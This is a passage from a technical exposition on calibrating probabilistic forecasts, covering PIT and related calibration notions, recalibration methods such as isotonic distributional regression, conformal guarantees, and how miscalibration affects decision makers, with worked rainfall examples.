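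Calibration is harder to define for distributions than for single events. One can require correct frequencies on average over all forecasts, among cases that share some part of the forecast, or among cases with the same forecast distribution.

### The probability integral transform

The most common check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is F(Y), the forecast distribution function evaluated at the outcome. If 4 mm of rain falls and the forecast gave a 30% chance of at most 4 mm, the PIT value is 0.3. When outcomes follow the forecast distributions, 30% of them fall below the forecast's 30% quantile, and the same holds for every other percentage. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecast is called probabilistically calibrated, or PIT-calibrated. The range between its 10% and 90% quantiles contains the outcome 80% of the time.

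For rainfall, a dry day has a positive probability, so F jumps at zero and the PIT needs an adjustment. If F gives a 40% chance of no rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.4.

A histogram of PIT values also shows how a forecast is miscalibrated. A U shape means the predictive distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in their tails, while a hump in the middle means they are too wide (Pion and Vazquez, 2025, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*).

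### Marginal, conditional and distributional calibration

The main notions fall into groups according to which cases one averages over.

| Group | Notion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: all cases together | Marginal calibration | The average of F(y) equals P(Y ≤ y), for every y |
| Marginal: all cases together | Probabilistic (PIT) calibration | F(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Conditional: cases that share one part of the forecast | Threshold calibration | P(Y ≤ t, given F(t)) = F(t), for every threshold t |
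| Conditional: cases that share one part of the forecast | Quantile calibration | P(Y ≤ q, given q) = α, where q is the forecast's α-quantile, for every α |
| Distributional: cases with the same whole forecast | Auto-calibration | P(Y ≤ y, given F) = F(y), for every y |
| Conditional on the features | Feature-conditional calibration | P(Y ≤ y, given X) = F(y), for every y |

The requirement for quantile calibration is the version for continuous outcomes.

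Neither marginal calibration nor PIT calibration implies the other. Suppose that half of all days are quiet and half are stormy. On quiet days a service forecasts a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 mm, but the rainfall is uniform from 0 to 5 mm. On stormy days it forecasts a uniform distribution from 10 to 20 mm, but the rainfall is uniform from 15 to 20 mm. The PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 on quiet days and from 0.5 to 1 on stormy days. Together they are uniform from 0 to 1, so the service is PIT-calibrated. It isn't marginally calibrated, because it gives an average probability of 25% to rainfall of at most 5 mm, which occurs on 50% of days.

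For the opposite case, suppose the rainfall is uniform from 0 to 10 mm on quiet days and from 10 to 20 mm on stormy days, but the service swaps its two forecasts. The average forecast is uniform from 0 to 20 mm, which matches the rainfall over the year, so the service is marginally calibrated even though every PIT value is 0 or 1.

A milder version of this second failure is common in practice. Weather services often run a model several times and take the share of runs at or below y as F(y). *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that this forecast is marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated, even if each run is an independent draw from exactly the right distribution. With nine such runs, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks among them, so it falls outside their range 20% of the time, although the forecast gives such outcomes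 zero probability.

Feature-conditional calibration is the strongest notion in the table because it requires F to be the true distribution for every combination of features. It implies auto-calibration, which implies all the others. Averaging the threshold condition over all cases gives marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove that quantile calibration implies PIT calibration when the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing on a shared range. If the forecaster also chooses from a countable set of distributions, threshold and quantile calibration are equivalent. Without such conditions, quantile calibration need not imply PIT calibration, and the paper gives a forecast for three ordered outcomes that is threshold and quantile calibrated but not PIT-calibrated.

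For a yes-or-no event, PIT, threshold and auto-calibration all reduce to the ordinary definition, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X). Marginal calibration reduces to global balance, which is weaker.

Even a forecast that passes several of these checks can be wrong about particular outcomes. The following example, adapted from Gneiting and Resin, has three equally frequent forecasts for a day with no rain, light rain or heavy rain:

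| Forecast: none, light, heavy | True frequencies: none, light, heavy |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecast chance of a dry day is calibrated. When that chance is 25%, the day is dry 10% of the time under one forecast and 40% of the time under the other, which averages to 25%. The chance of heavy rain is calibrated for the same reason. The forecasts are therefore threshold calibrated, and they are also PIT-calibrated. But light rain occurs on only 10% of the days when its forecast chance is 25%, and on 80% of the days when its forecast chance is 50%. Someone who only needs to know whether it will be dry, or whether rain will be heavy, can take these forecasts at face value, but someone who cares about light rain can't.

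Auto-calibration rules out such errors, but it doesn't make a forecast informative. A service that issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is auto-calibrated, like the base-rate forecaster. Auto-calibration also doesn't guarantee that a summary of the forecast, such as its variance, will match the outcomes when cases are grouped by that summary alone. Suppose the average μ varies from day to day with variance 1, and the outcome varies around μ with variance 1. The perfect forecast has variance 1 every day, so grouping days by forecast variance puts them all in one group. The outcomes in that group have variance 2, because μ varies too.

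Papers use the names of these notions inconsistently, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. "Conditional" may mean conditional on the forecast or on the features. In work on prediction intervals, "marginal coverage" means correct coverage on average over all cases, which follows from PIT calibration and not from marginal calibration. Some machine-learning papers call PIT calibration "quantile calibration" and auto-calibration "distribution calibration". Derr and colleagues use "distribution calibration" more broadly, for forecasts that are right on average among cases that share a chosen property of the forecast, such as its most likely class.

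### Several classes

A model that sorts images into k classes outputs a list of k probabilities that add up to 1. Full calibration, which is auto-calibration for such lists, means that among all cases with the same list, each class occurs as often as its listed probability. With many classes, there are too many possible lists to check this. If the probabilities are multiples of 10%, there are 66 possible lists for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Derr and colleagues consider full calibration unrealistic for large numbers of classes, and most work uses weaker notions.

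Class-by-class calibration treats each class as a separate yes-or-no event. If a model is calibrated this way, 30% of the images to which it gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 show a cat, and likewise for the other classes. Top-class calibration, also called confidence calibration, concerns only the model's first choice, which should be right in 80% of the cases where its probability is 0.8. A stricter version requires this separately for each class the model can pick first.

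Full calibration implies all of these, but class-by-class and top-class calibration do not imply each other. Resin and colleagues describe a model that always forecasts 40%, 30% and 30% when the true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The model is top-class calibrated, because its first choice is right 40% of the time. It is not calibrated class by class, because its forecast is too low for the second class, which is actually the most common, and much too high for the third.

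The names conflict here too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced top-class calibration under the name "perfect calibration". Resin and colleagues found "top-label calibration" used for both the ordinary version and the stricter one, and "marginal calibration" used for the class-by-class notion.

### Quantile recalibration

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended recalibration from single probabilities to distributions. Their method corrects the PIT values and has four steps:

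1. Run the frozen model on the held-out cases and compute the PIT value of each outcome.
2. For each of these values p, compute the share of PIT values that are at most p.
3. Fit a non-decreasing function R to the resulting points. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.
4. Replace every new forecast F(y) by R(F(y)).

If 80 out of 100 outcomes fall below the forecast's 95% quantile, then R(0.95) = 0.8, and the method relabels that point as the 80% quantile. With unlimited data, R(p) is the true probability that F(Y) ≤ p, and the corrected forecast is PIT-calibrated because

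P(R(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(u)) = u.

Suppose ten held-out cases have PIT values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.45, 0.60, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. The model's 80% interval runs from its 10% quantile to its 90% quantile, so it contains an outcome whenever the PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9. Only four of the ten values are in that range, so the interval covered 40% of the outcomes. The values cluster near 0 and 1, which means the forecast distributions are too narrow.

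Three values are at most 0.1 and seven are at most 0.9, so R(0.1) = 0.3 and R(0.9) = 0.7. The model's 80% interval is really a 40% interval. R reaches 0.1 at 0.02 and 0.9 at 0.97, so the corrected 80% interval runs from the model's 2% quantile to its 97% quantile. Eight of the ten PIT values are above 0.02 and no higher than 0.97, as required. If the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 5 °C, the 80% interval widens from 13.6–26.4 °C to 9.7–29.4 °C.

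In this use, isotonic regression has nothing to pool, because a cumulative share can only rise. It simply passes through the ten points.

The corrected interval covers exactly 80% of the held-out outcomes, but on average it covers a smaller share of new ones. The ten held-out PIT values divide the range from 0 to 1 into eleven gaps. If a new case is exchangeable with those ten, its PIT value is equally likely to fall into any gap. Eight gaps lie between the lowest and ninth-lowest values, so the expected coverage is 8/11, or about 73%. With 1,000 held-out cases, it is 800/1,001, or about 79.9%.

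Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small public datasets, measuring the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies on test data. Recalibration reduced this error for a neural network on all eight datasets and for a Bayesian linear regression on six. They fitted R to the training data, despite advising the use of a separate set, and reported no significant overfitting. This result may not hold for models that fit their training data more closely. Recalibration also widens the intervals of an overconfident model, as in the temperature example.

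### Errors that one global correction leaves behind

Quantile recalibration applies the same function R to every forecast. In the example of quiet and stormy days, the PIT values are already uniform, so R(p) = p and the forecasts remain too high on every quiet day and too low on every stormy day. Errors for rare outcomes can also remain, because these outcomes contribute very few PIT values and so have little influence on R.

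One response is to let the correction depend on the forecast. In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021) summarise each forecast distribution by a few features and train a second model to predict the outcome's distribution from those features. They aim for auto-calibration, but how close they get depends on how well the second model fits.

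Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, proposed a separate correction for each range of outcomes. The user divides the possible outcomes into intervals, such as negative and positive prices. For an interval I from a to b, the forecast distribution restricted to I is

F_I(y) = (F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

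A forecast F is outcome-conditionally calibrated on I if the values F_I(Y), where F_I is F restricted to I, are uniform among cases whose outcome falls in I, and the average forecast probability of I equals the frequency of such cases. Restricting F is necessary because ordinary PIT values are not uniform among, say, the wettest days, even for a perfect forecast. On most of those days, more rain fell than the forecast's median.

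To achieve this, Wessel and Allen apply quantile recalibration separately within each interval, using only the held-out cases whose outcomes fall there. They then rescale the intervals' probabilities to match the observed frequencies and join the pieces into one distribution. With intervals of 0 to 10 mm and 10 to 20 mm, this method makes both forecasts in the rain example exactly right. On the lower interval, the restricted PIT values run only from 0 to 0.5, so the correction compresses the quiet-day forecast to a uniform distribution from 0 to 5 mm. On the upper interval, it moves the stormy-day forecast to between 15 and 20 mm.

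Wessel and Allen tried the method on a neural network's day-ahead forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. Each week, they refitted every correction to the preceding 182 days. Prices were negative in only 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, but negative prices matter to traders and producers.

| Method | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
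|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0009 | 0.061 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.064 | 2.67 |
| Forecast-dependent recalibration | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 2.70 |

All four sets of forecasts look excellent when judged on all prices together. Among negative prices, only outcome-conditional recalibration removed most of the error, though it made CRPS about 2% worse than no recalibration did. The other forecasts predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred, but put them too far below zero.

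The proof that this method gives calibrated forecasts assumes that the corrections are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated from a finite sample. If 2% to 3% of hours have negative prices, a 182-day window of 4,368 hours contains only around 100 of them. Calibration within each interval also doesn't guarantee PIT calibration overall, although in Wessel and Allen's tests on public datasets the overall error was only slightly higher than with quantile recalibration. All forecasts within an interval still share one correction, so if some are too high and others too low for the same range of outcomes, the errors can cancel, as in the global method.

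### Isotonic distributional regression

Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) fits a distribution for each input rather than applying a shared correction. In *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) assume that a higher input, such as a higher rainfall forecast from a weather model, goes with a distribution shifted towards higher outcomes. For every threshold z, the probability that the outcome Y is at most z should then fall or stay level as the input rises. For each threshold, IDR labels each outcome by whether Y ≤ z and runs isotonic regression on these labels, with the direction reversed.

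Here are four days, ordered by the model's forecast, with the probabilities that IDR fits:

| Model's forecast (mm) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rain (mm) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Probability of at most 2 mm | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability of at most 4 mm | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability of at most 6 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of at most 9 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the 4 mm threshold, the labels are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The second and third are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools them and gives each a probability of 1/2. For the 2 mm threshold, it pools the first three days. Each column is a complete distribution. For the day with a 5 mm forecast, for example, IDR gives probability 1/3 to 2 mm, 1/6 to 4 mm and 1/2 to 6 mm.

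Every row is an isotonic fit, so its probabilities match the frequencies in the fitting data, which makes IDR threshold calibrated on that data. Henzi and colleagues prove that IDR is the unique fit that minimizes average CRPS among those that respect the order. It is also optimal for a large family of other proper scores, including those that give extra weight to certain thresholds or quantiles. In their case study, IDR predicted rainfall about as well as methods designed for that purpose, and the only setting to choose was the ordering of the inputs.

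IDR can turn single-number forecasts into distributions, and it can also recalibrate forecasts that are already distributions. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) does the latter, using the original forecast distributions as inputs. One distribution ranks above another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold. Distributions whose CDFs cross can't be ranked this way, so the approach needs enough pairs that don't cross. The goal is isotonic calibration, which is slightly weaker than auto-calibration because it tolerates departures where the true distributions go against the forecasts' ranking. Under mild conditions, it still implies threshold, quantile and PIT calibration.

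If the assumed order is correct, the squared error of the fitted distribution functions shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3), according to *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025). This error measures how far the fitted distributions are from the true ones. Calibration for new cases, a separate property, can be guaranteed without any assumption about the order.

### A guarantee for new cases

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, obtain such a guarantee by extending the idea behind Venn–Abers prediction. The forecaster adds the new case to the held-out data with a made-up outcome, fits IDR to all n + 1 cases and records the distribution for the new case. Repeating this for every possible outcome gives a band of distributions. In practice, two fits are enough, one with an outcome below all the observed ones and one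 with an outcome above them, because raising an outcome can only shift the fitted distributions upwards.

Suppose the weather model forecasts 6 mm for a fifth day. At the 4 mm threshold, if the outcome is very low, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the fitted probability for the new day is 2/3. If the outcome is very high, the labels are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the probability is 1/3. The band for the chance of at most 4 mm therefore runs from 1/3 to 2/3.

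Let G be the distribution that IDR would give the new case if its true outcome were included. Nobody can compute G in advance, but it always lies inside the band. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, G is isotonically calibrated for the new outcome, and so, for every threshold t,

P(new outcome ≤ t, given G(t)) = G(t).

The argument is the same as for Venn–Abers prediction. The fit is calibrated on all n + 1 cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them. The argument holds for any number of held-out cases. Ziegel (2026) points out in *Calibration of probabilistic predictions* that it doesn't require higher inputs to go with higher outcomes.

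The guarantee covers G, not any particular distribution the forecaster picks from the band. It also holds only on average over possible samples and new cases, so calibration can still fail for one fixed held-out set or for people with particular features. Data that change over time may not be exchangeable, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

A wide band makes the guarantee less useful, and stronger calibration usually requires a wider band. Allen and colleagues compare three constructions:

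| Construction | Kind of calibration guaranteed inside the band | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Classical conformal prediction | PIT calibration | At most 1/(n + 1) |
| Conformal binning | Auto-calibration | 1/(m + 1), with m held-out cases in the same bin |
| Conformal IDR | Isotonic calibration | At most 14n^(−1/6) on average |

Conformal binning groups cases with similar inputs and forecasts the distribution of outcomes in each group. For conformal IDR, the bound in the table is below 1 only when n exceeds about 7.5 million, but actual bands can be much narrower. In a simulation with 512 cases, the band was narrow for typical inputs but reached a width of 1 at the edges of the data, which leaves the probability completely undetermined. Allen and colleagues suggest reporting the width with each forecast as a measure of how much information the data contain about similar cases.

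They also tested single distributions chosen from the bands, on simulated data whose outcomes vary more at higher inputs. With 2,000 training cases, all three constructions produced nearly uniform PIT values, but the classical one, based on least-squares regression, overstated the uncertainty at low thresholds and understated it at high ones. The other two were close to threshold calibrated, and their CRPS was about 8% lower.

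## What miscalibration costs a decision maker

Forecasters rarely know what people will do with their forecasts. People might use the same chance of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party outdoors or water a garden, and each of them has something different to lose. The main argument for calibration is that all of them can take the forecast at face value, whatever their payoffs. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) splits this argument into two guarantees. "No surprises" means that people who act on the forecasts lose, on average, as much as the forecasts led them to expect. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have served them better.

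### Decision tasks and best responses

A decision task consists of a set of actions and a payoff u(a, y) for every action a and outcome y. Someone who trusts a forecast p picks the best response, which is the action a that maximises

p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0).

With only two options, acting and not acting, the best response comes down to a threshold. Suppose a false alarm (acting when the event doesn't happen) costs A, and a miss (not acting when it does) costs B. The expected loss is (1 − p)A from acting and pB from not acting, so acting is better when

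p > A / (A + B).

In an example from Gopalan and Hu, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. This person should therefore carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above a threshold of 10%.

This rule is safe with calibrated forecasts because someone who sees only the forecast has to treat all cases with forecast p alike. Calibration means that the event happens in a share p of those cases, so the best action for a probability of p is also the best action for the group. This holds for every p and for any payoffs.

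Conversely, if the best response is optimal in every decision task, the forecasts must be calibrated. One task is enough to prove this. The user names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², so the best response is to name the forecast f. Its expected payoff is lower than that of naming the true frequency c by E(f − c)², the calibration loss of the Brier score, which is zero only for a calibrated forecast.

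### Two users of the same rain model

The earlier rain model forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, but the true frequencies of rain after those forecasts are 0.2 and 0.8. If a false alarm has loss t and a miss has loss 1 − t, then t is the probability of rain above which the decision maker should act.

A user with a threshold of 0.5 acts on days when the forecast is 0.6 but not when it is 0.4. Recalibration would change these forecasts to 0.8 and 0.2, but the user would still act on the same days. As Hu and Wu point out, the miscalibration therefore causes this user no loss.

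A user with a threshold of 0.3 acts every day, because both forecasts are above 0.3. On days when the forecast is 0.4, acting is a mistake because its average loss is 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24, while the average loss from not acting would be 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.14. The user loses an extra 0.10 on half the days, so the average loss from miscalibration is 0.05 per day.

| Threshold | Loss expected from the forecasts | Actual loss | Actual loss after recalibration |
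|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The user with a threshold of 0.5 takes the right actions, but the loss is half of what the forecasts implied. The user with a threshold of 0.3 acts every day, so the expected loss depends only on the average forecast. Because the model is right on average, this expected loss is correct, even though half the actions are wrong.

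For cases with forecast p, true frequency c and decision threshold t, the expected loss per case is t(1 − c) from acting and (1 − t)c from not acting. The difference is t − c, so miscalibration increases the expected loss by |t − c| if t lies between p and c, and does not change it otherwise.

### Swap regret and calibration decision loss

Swap regret measures how much better a user could have done by following a rule such as "whenever I took an umbrella, I should have left it at home". The rule can replace each action with another, but it must make the same replacement every time that action occurred. Foster and Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecast is calibrated exactly when no user who best responds to it has any swap regret, whatever the task. Calibration rules out swap regret because the best response to each forecast value is already optimal across the occasions when that value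 was forecast. The number-naming task gives the converse, because the action there is the forecast itself, so swapping actions amounts to recalibrating.

The words "whatever the task" are essential. The user with a threshold of 0.3 has no swap regret, because the only available swap, from always acting to never acting, would raise the loss from 0.15 to 0.35. This user can recover the 0.05 only by treating the 0.4 days and the 0.6 days differently.

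Hu and Wu use this idea to define a measure of miscalibration, the calibration decision loss (CDL). It is the most that any user's payoff could improve through recalibration, over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. It equals the largest swap regret over those tasks. The payoff range only sets the scale, since doubling every payoff doubles the loss.

The rain model causes a large loss in a task with three actions: betting on rain, betting on a dry day, or declining to bet. The payoff is 1 for a correct bet, 0 for a wrong one and 0.61 for declining. With forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, the better bet has an expected payoff of 0.6, so the user declines every day. With the corrected forecasts, the user would bet every day and win 80% of the time. The loss is 0.19, and it approaches 0.2 as the payoff for declining falls towards 0.6. No task with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a loss above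 0.2, so the model's CDL is 0.2.

That happens to equal its ECE. For other models the two can differ, but only within limits that Hu and Wu give:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

The lower bound comes from the number-naming task, where the loss is E[(f − c)²]. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this loss is at least ECE².

For the upper bound, take the cases with forecast p and true frequency c. Let a be the best response to p, let b be the best response to c, and write U(a, q) for the expected payoff of action a when the event has probability q. The user loses U(b, c) − U(a, c). Since a is the best response to p, U(a, p) is at least U(b, p), and so

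U(b, c) − U(a, c) ≤ [U(b, c) − U(b, p)] + [U(a, p) − U(a, c)].

Each bracket compares the payoff of one action at two probabilities. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing the probability by |c − p| changes the expected payoff by at most |c − p|. The loss is therefore at most 2|c − p| for these cases, and averaging over all cases gives a bound of 2 · ECE.

### Why ECE often overstates the loss

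Gopalan and Hu give one example near each end of this range. Suppose a model always forecasts 0.5 and the event happens 55% of the time, so the ECE is 0.05. A forecast of 0.5 favors neither side, so someone who has to bet on the outcome may bet against the event and win 45% of the time instead of 55%. The CDL is 0.10, twice the ECE.

Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is too high by 0.05. The ECE is again 0.05, but the CDL is less than 0.003. For a user with a threshold of 0.5, the error changes the decision only when the forecast is between 0.5 and 0.55, which is about 5% of cases. Even then the user loses little, because the true frequency is close to the threshold and the two actions are almost equally good. ECE also counts the error in the other cases, where it doesn't change what this user does.

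In practice, most models give spread-out forecasts, so the second example is probably more typical. ECE then overstates the harm to any single user. It is still useful as a warning, because a small ECE guarantees a small loss for every user.

Distance from calibration gives no such guarantee. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Changing every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the model perfectly calibrated. But a user who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% carries one on every dry day and on no rainy day.

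Hartline and colleagues suggest adding random noise to such forecasts. Noise much larger than 0.01 points mixes the dry days with the rainy ones, so that it rains on about half the days with any given forecast, and the user is no longer misled. They prove that if the distance from calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces ECE and CDL to order √ε, and that no other method that adjusts each forecast separately guarantees a better rate. Their method doesn't use the outcomes. A user with held-out outcomes could do far better here by recalibrating, which would turn the two forecasts into 0 and 1.

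### U-calibration

U-calibration error, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the most that any user with bounded payoffs loses by following the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. If this error is zero, no such user has reason to ignore the forecasts, but some may still have good reason to correct them.

Hu and Wu give an example in which the U-calibration error is zero but recalibration would still help some users. Their model forecasts 1/4 on half the days, when it never rains, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. A user with a threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 makes the right choice every day. A user with a threshold outside that range makes the same choice every day, as they would with a constant forecast of 1/2. No user does worse than with the constant forecast, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 0.2 acts every day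 and loses 0.2 on each dry day, so recalibration would save them an average of 0.1 per day. The 0.4/0.6 model also has a U-calibration error of zero, for the same reason.

Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that forecasters who know the true probabilities can lower their expected U-calibration error by exaggerating their uncertainty. They propose using step calibration error instead, which is the largest total bias, over all cutoffs, of the forecasts at or below the cutoff. It still limits how much any user can lose relative to the best constant forecast, but it penalises exaggerated uncertainty. The 1/4–3/4 model's step calibration error, averaged over all days, is 0.125.

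### Moving the threshold instead

The user with a threshold of 0.3 could fix the problem without changing the forecasts, by acting only when the forecast is above 0.5. This gives the right action every day and lowers the loss from 0.15 to 0.10, as recalibration does.

Gopalan and Hu prove that no decision rule based on a forecast can gain more than best responding to its recalibrated version. With two actions, that means acting whenever the true frequency c(p) is above t. If the calibration curve is increasing, this is the same as acting whenever p is above some threshold t′, so moving the threshold from t to t′ gives this user the full benefit of recalibration.

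Moving the threshold helps other users less. Each new pair of costs needs its own threshold, and if the costs vary from case to case, as they might between patients, finding all the thresholds amounts to estimating the whole calibration curve. The forecasts also still predict the wrong loss. After moving the threshold to 0.5, the user in the example would still expect to lose 0.20 per day, twice the actual loss.

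Moving the threshold can also fail if the calibration curve decreases anywhere. In an earlier example, a model forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the event happens in 30%, 70% and 50% of those cases, respectively. A user with a threshold of 0.55 should act only when the forecast is 0.5, but no single cutoff allows this. With the best cutoff, the user acts at both 0.5 and 0.8, and incurs an avoidable average loss of 0.05 in the third of cases where the forecast is 0.8. Isotonic regression does no better, since it gives both groups a forecast of 0.6.

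Applying a non-decreasing correction and then a threshold is equivalent to applying a different threshold to the original forecast. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best non-decreasing correction for every bounded proper loss at once, even if the best correction differs from loss to loss. A single isotonic fit therefore does about as well for each user choosing between two actions as that user's own best threshold on the original forecast. I consider this the strongest decision-theoretic argument for isotonic regression, because the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the users.

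Gopalan and colleagues also define a version of CDL that counts only what users could gain from non-decreasing corrections. Up to constant factors, it lies between the cutoff calibration error and its square. Unlike the full CDL, it can be estimated from a finite sample. They prove a similar guarantee for histogram binning with equally many cases in each bin, for corrections that may rise and fall a limited number of times. They leave open how to handle many classes.

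### Many classes

Full calibration protects every user, but the number of labels needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Class-by-class and top-class calibration are easy to check but protect few users. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that top-class calibration is exactly what a user needs when choosing between naming a class and saying "I don't know" for a fixed loss, which is a different task from a hospital's choice between treatments.

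Their alternative, decision calibration, is defined for a set of loss functions. It requires the average loss computed from the forecasts to equal the actual average loss, for every loss in the set and every decision rule that is a best response for some loss in the set. This gives "no surprises" directly. It also implies "no regrets", because the forecast loss of a user's best response is no higher than that of any other such rule, and each rule's forecast loss equals its actual loss.

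Limiting the number of actions reduces the data needed. Suppose a model gives probabilities for seven skin conditions and a hospital decides whether to treat. With these two actions, decision calibration requires the average forecast for each condition to match the share of patients who have it, both among the treated and among the untreated. This must hold whatever losses the hospital assigns to treating or not treating each condition. Each set of losses divides the forecasts into two regions with a flat boundary, which a few numbers can describe. The number of labels needed is therefore only polynomial in the numbers of actions and classes. Limiting the actions doesn't reduce the data needed for a yes-or-no event, because forecasts that are unbiased above every threshold are already calibrated.

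To recalibrate a model, Zhao and colleagues search for the division into regions with the largest errors, shift the forecasts in each region by the average error there, and repeat. The search is the difficult step. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for two actions, although it needs few labels. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries between regions with smooth ones and search by gradient descent. This works in practice but may miss the division with the largest errors.

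On a dataset of skin lesions, the uncorrected model usually led the hospital to expect a much smaller loss than it incurred. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses nearly matched. In a test with three actions and 500 random loss functions, recalibration narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss but reduced the actual loss only slightly, so the benefit was mostly more accurate loss estimates rather than better decisions. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap shrank by less, and the method was more prone to overfitting.

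### Forecasts of quantities

The same problem arises when the forecast is a whole distribution. The PIT-calibrated service described earlier forecasts 0 to 10 mm of rain on quiet days, when at most 5 mm falls, and 10 to 20 mm on stormy days, when at least 15 mm falls. An organiser puts up a tent if the chance of more than 5 mm is above 0.3, with a loss of 0.3 for an unnecessary tent and 0.7 for a missing one. The forecast chance is 0.5 on quiet days, so the organiser puts up the tent on those days as well as on stormy ones. The organiser expects to lose 0.075 per day on average but loses 0.15, because the tent is never needed on a quiet day.

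Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, call the difference between expected and actual average loss the reliability gap. They prove that it is zero for all two-action decisions based on a cutoff, whatever the costs, exactly when

P(F(Y) ≤ c, given F(y₀) ≤ α) = c for every outcome cutoff y₀ and all α and c between 0 and 1.

In other words, the PIT values must be uniform among the cases where the user takes one action, and they are then also uniform among the rest. Sahoo and colleagues call this threshold calibration. It is stricter than the threshold calibration in the previous section, which only concerns the probability of Y ≤ t among cases with the same F(t).

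Their algorithm finds the y₀ and α with the largest error, splits the cases there, applies quantile recalibration to each part and repeats. They tested it on several datasets, including forecasts of how long patients stay in hospital, which a hospital might use to schedule new admissions. It reduced the reliability gap more than ordinary quantile recalibration did. On a protein dataset, the ordinary method increased the gap at some cutoffs. Aiming for full auto-calibration with a flexible model increased both the gap and the actual loss, possibly because too few held-out cases had similar forecasts.

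Sahoo and colleagues stress that predicting a loss accurately does not make it small. For example, a service that issues the long-run distribution every day satisfies their condition, so its users can predict their losses accurately, but those losses may still be large.

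## How a calibrated forecast can still give poor decisions

The guarantees in the previous section compare a user's decisions only with other decisions based on the same forecast. Calibration means that the average outcome among cases that share a forecast matches the forecast, but individual cases can be far from that average. A user who could tell those cases apart might make much better decisions.

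Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 in half of the cases and 0.9 in the other half, and a model forecasts 0.5 for every case. The forecast is calibrated because the event happens in half of all cases. A user earns 1 for acting when the event happens or not acting when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise, so acting is the better choice when the probability is above 0.5. With a forecast of 0.5 for every case, the user earns 0.5 on average whether they act or not. Someone who knew the true probabilities would act only on the 0.9 cases and earn 0.9 on average. The difference, called the regret, is 0.4, and recalibration can't reduce it because the forecast is already calibrated.

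### Two parts of the regret

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, compare what a user would earn from the raw forecast, from the recalibrated forecast and from the true probabilities, applying the same threshold each time. Recalibration never lowers the expected payoff, and knowing the true probabilities never lowers it further. The user's total regret is therefore the sum of two gaps, neither of them negative:

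total regret = calibration regret + grouping regret.

Calibration regret is the payoff the user would gain by recalibrating the forecasts. Grouping regret is the further payoff they would gain by knowing the true probability of each case.

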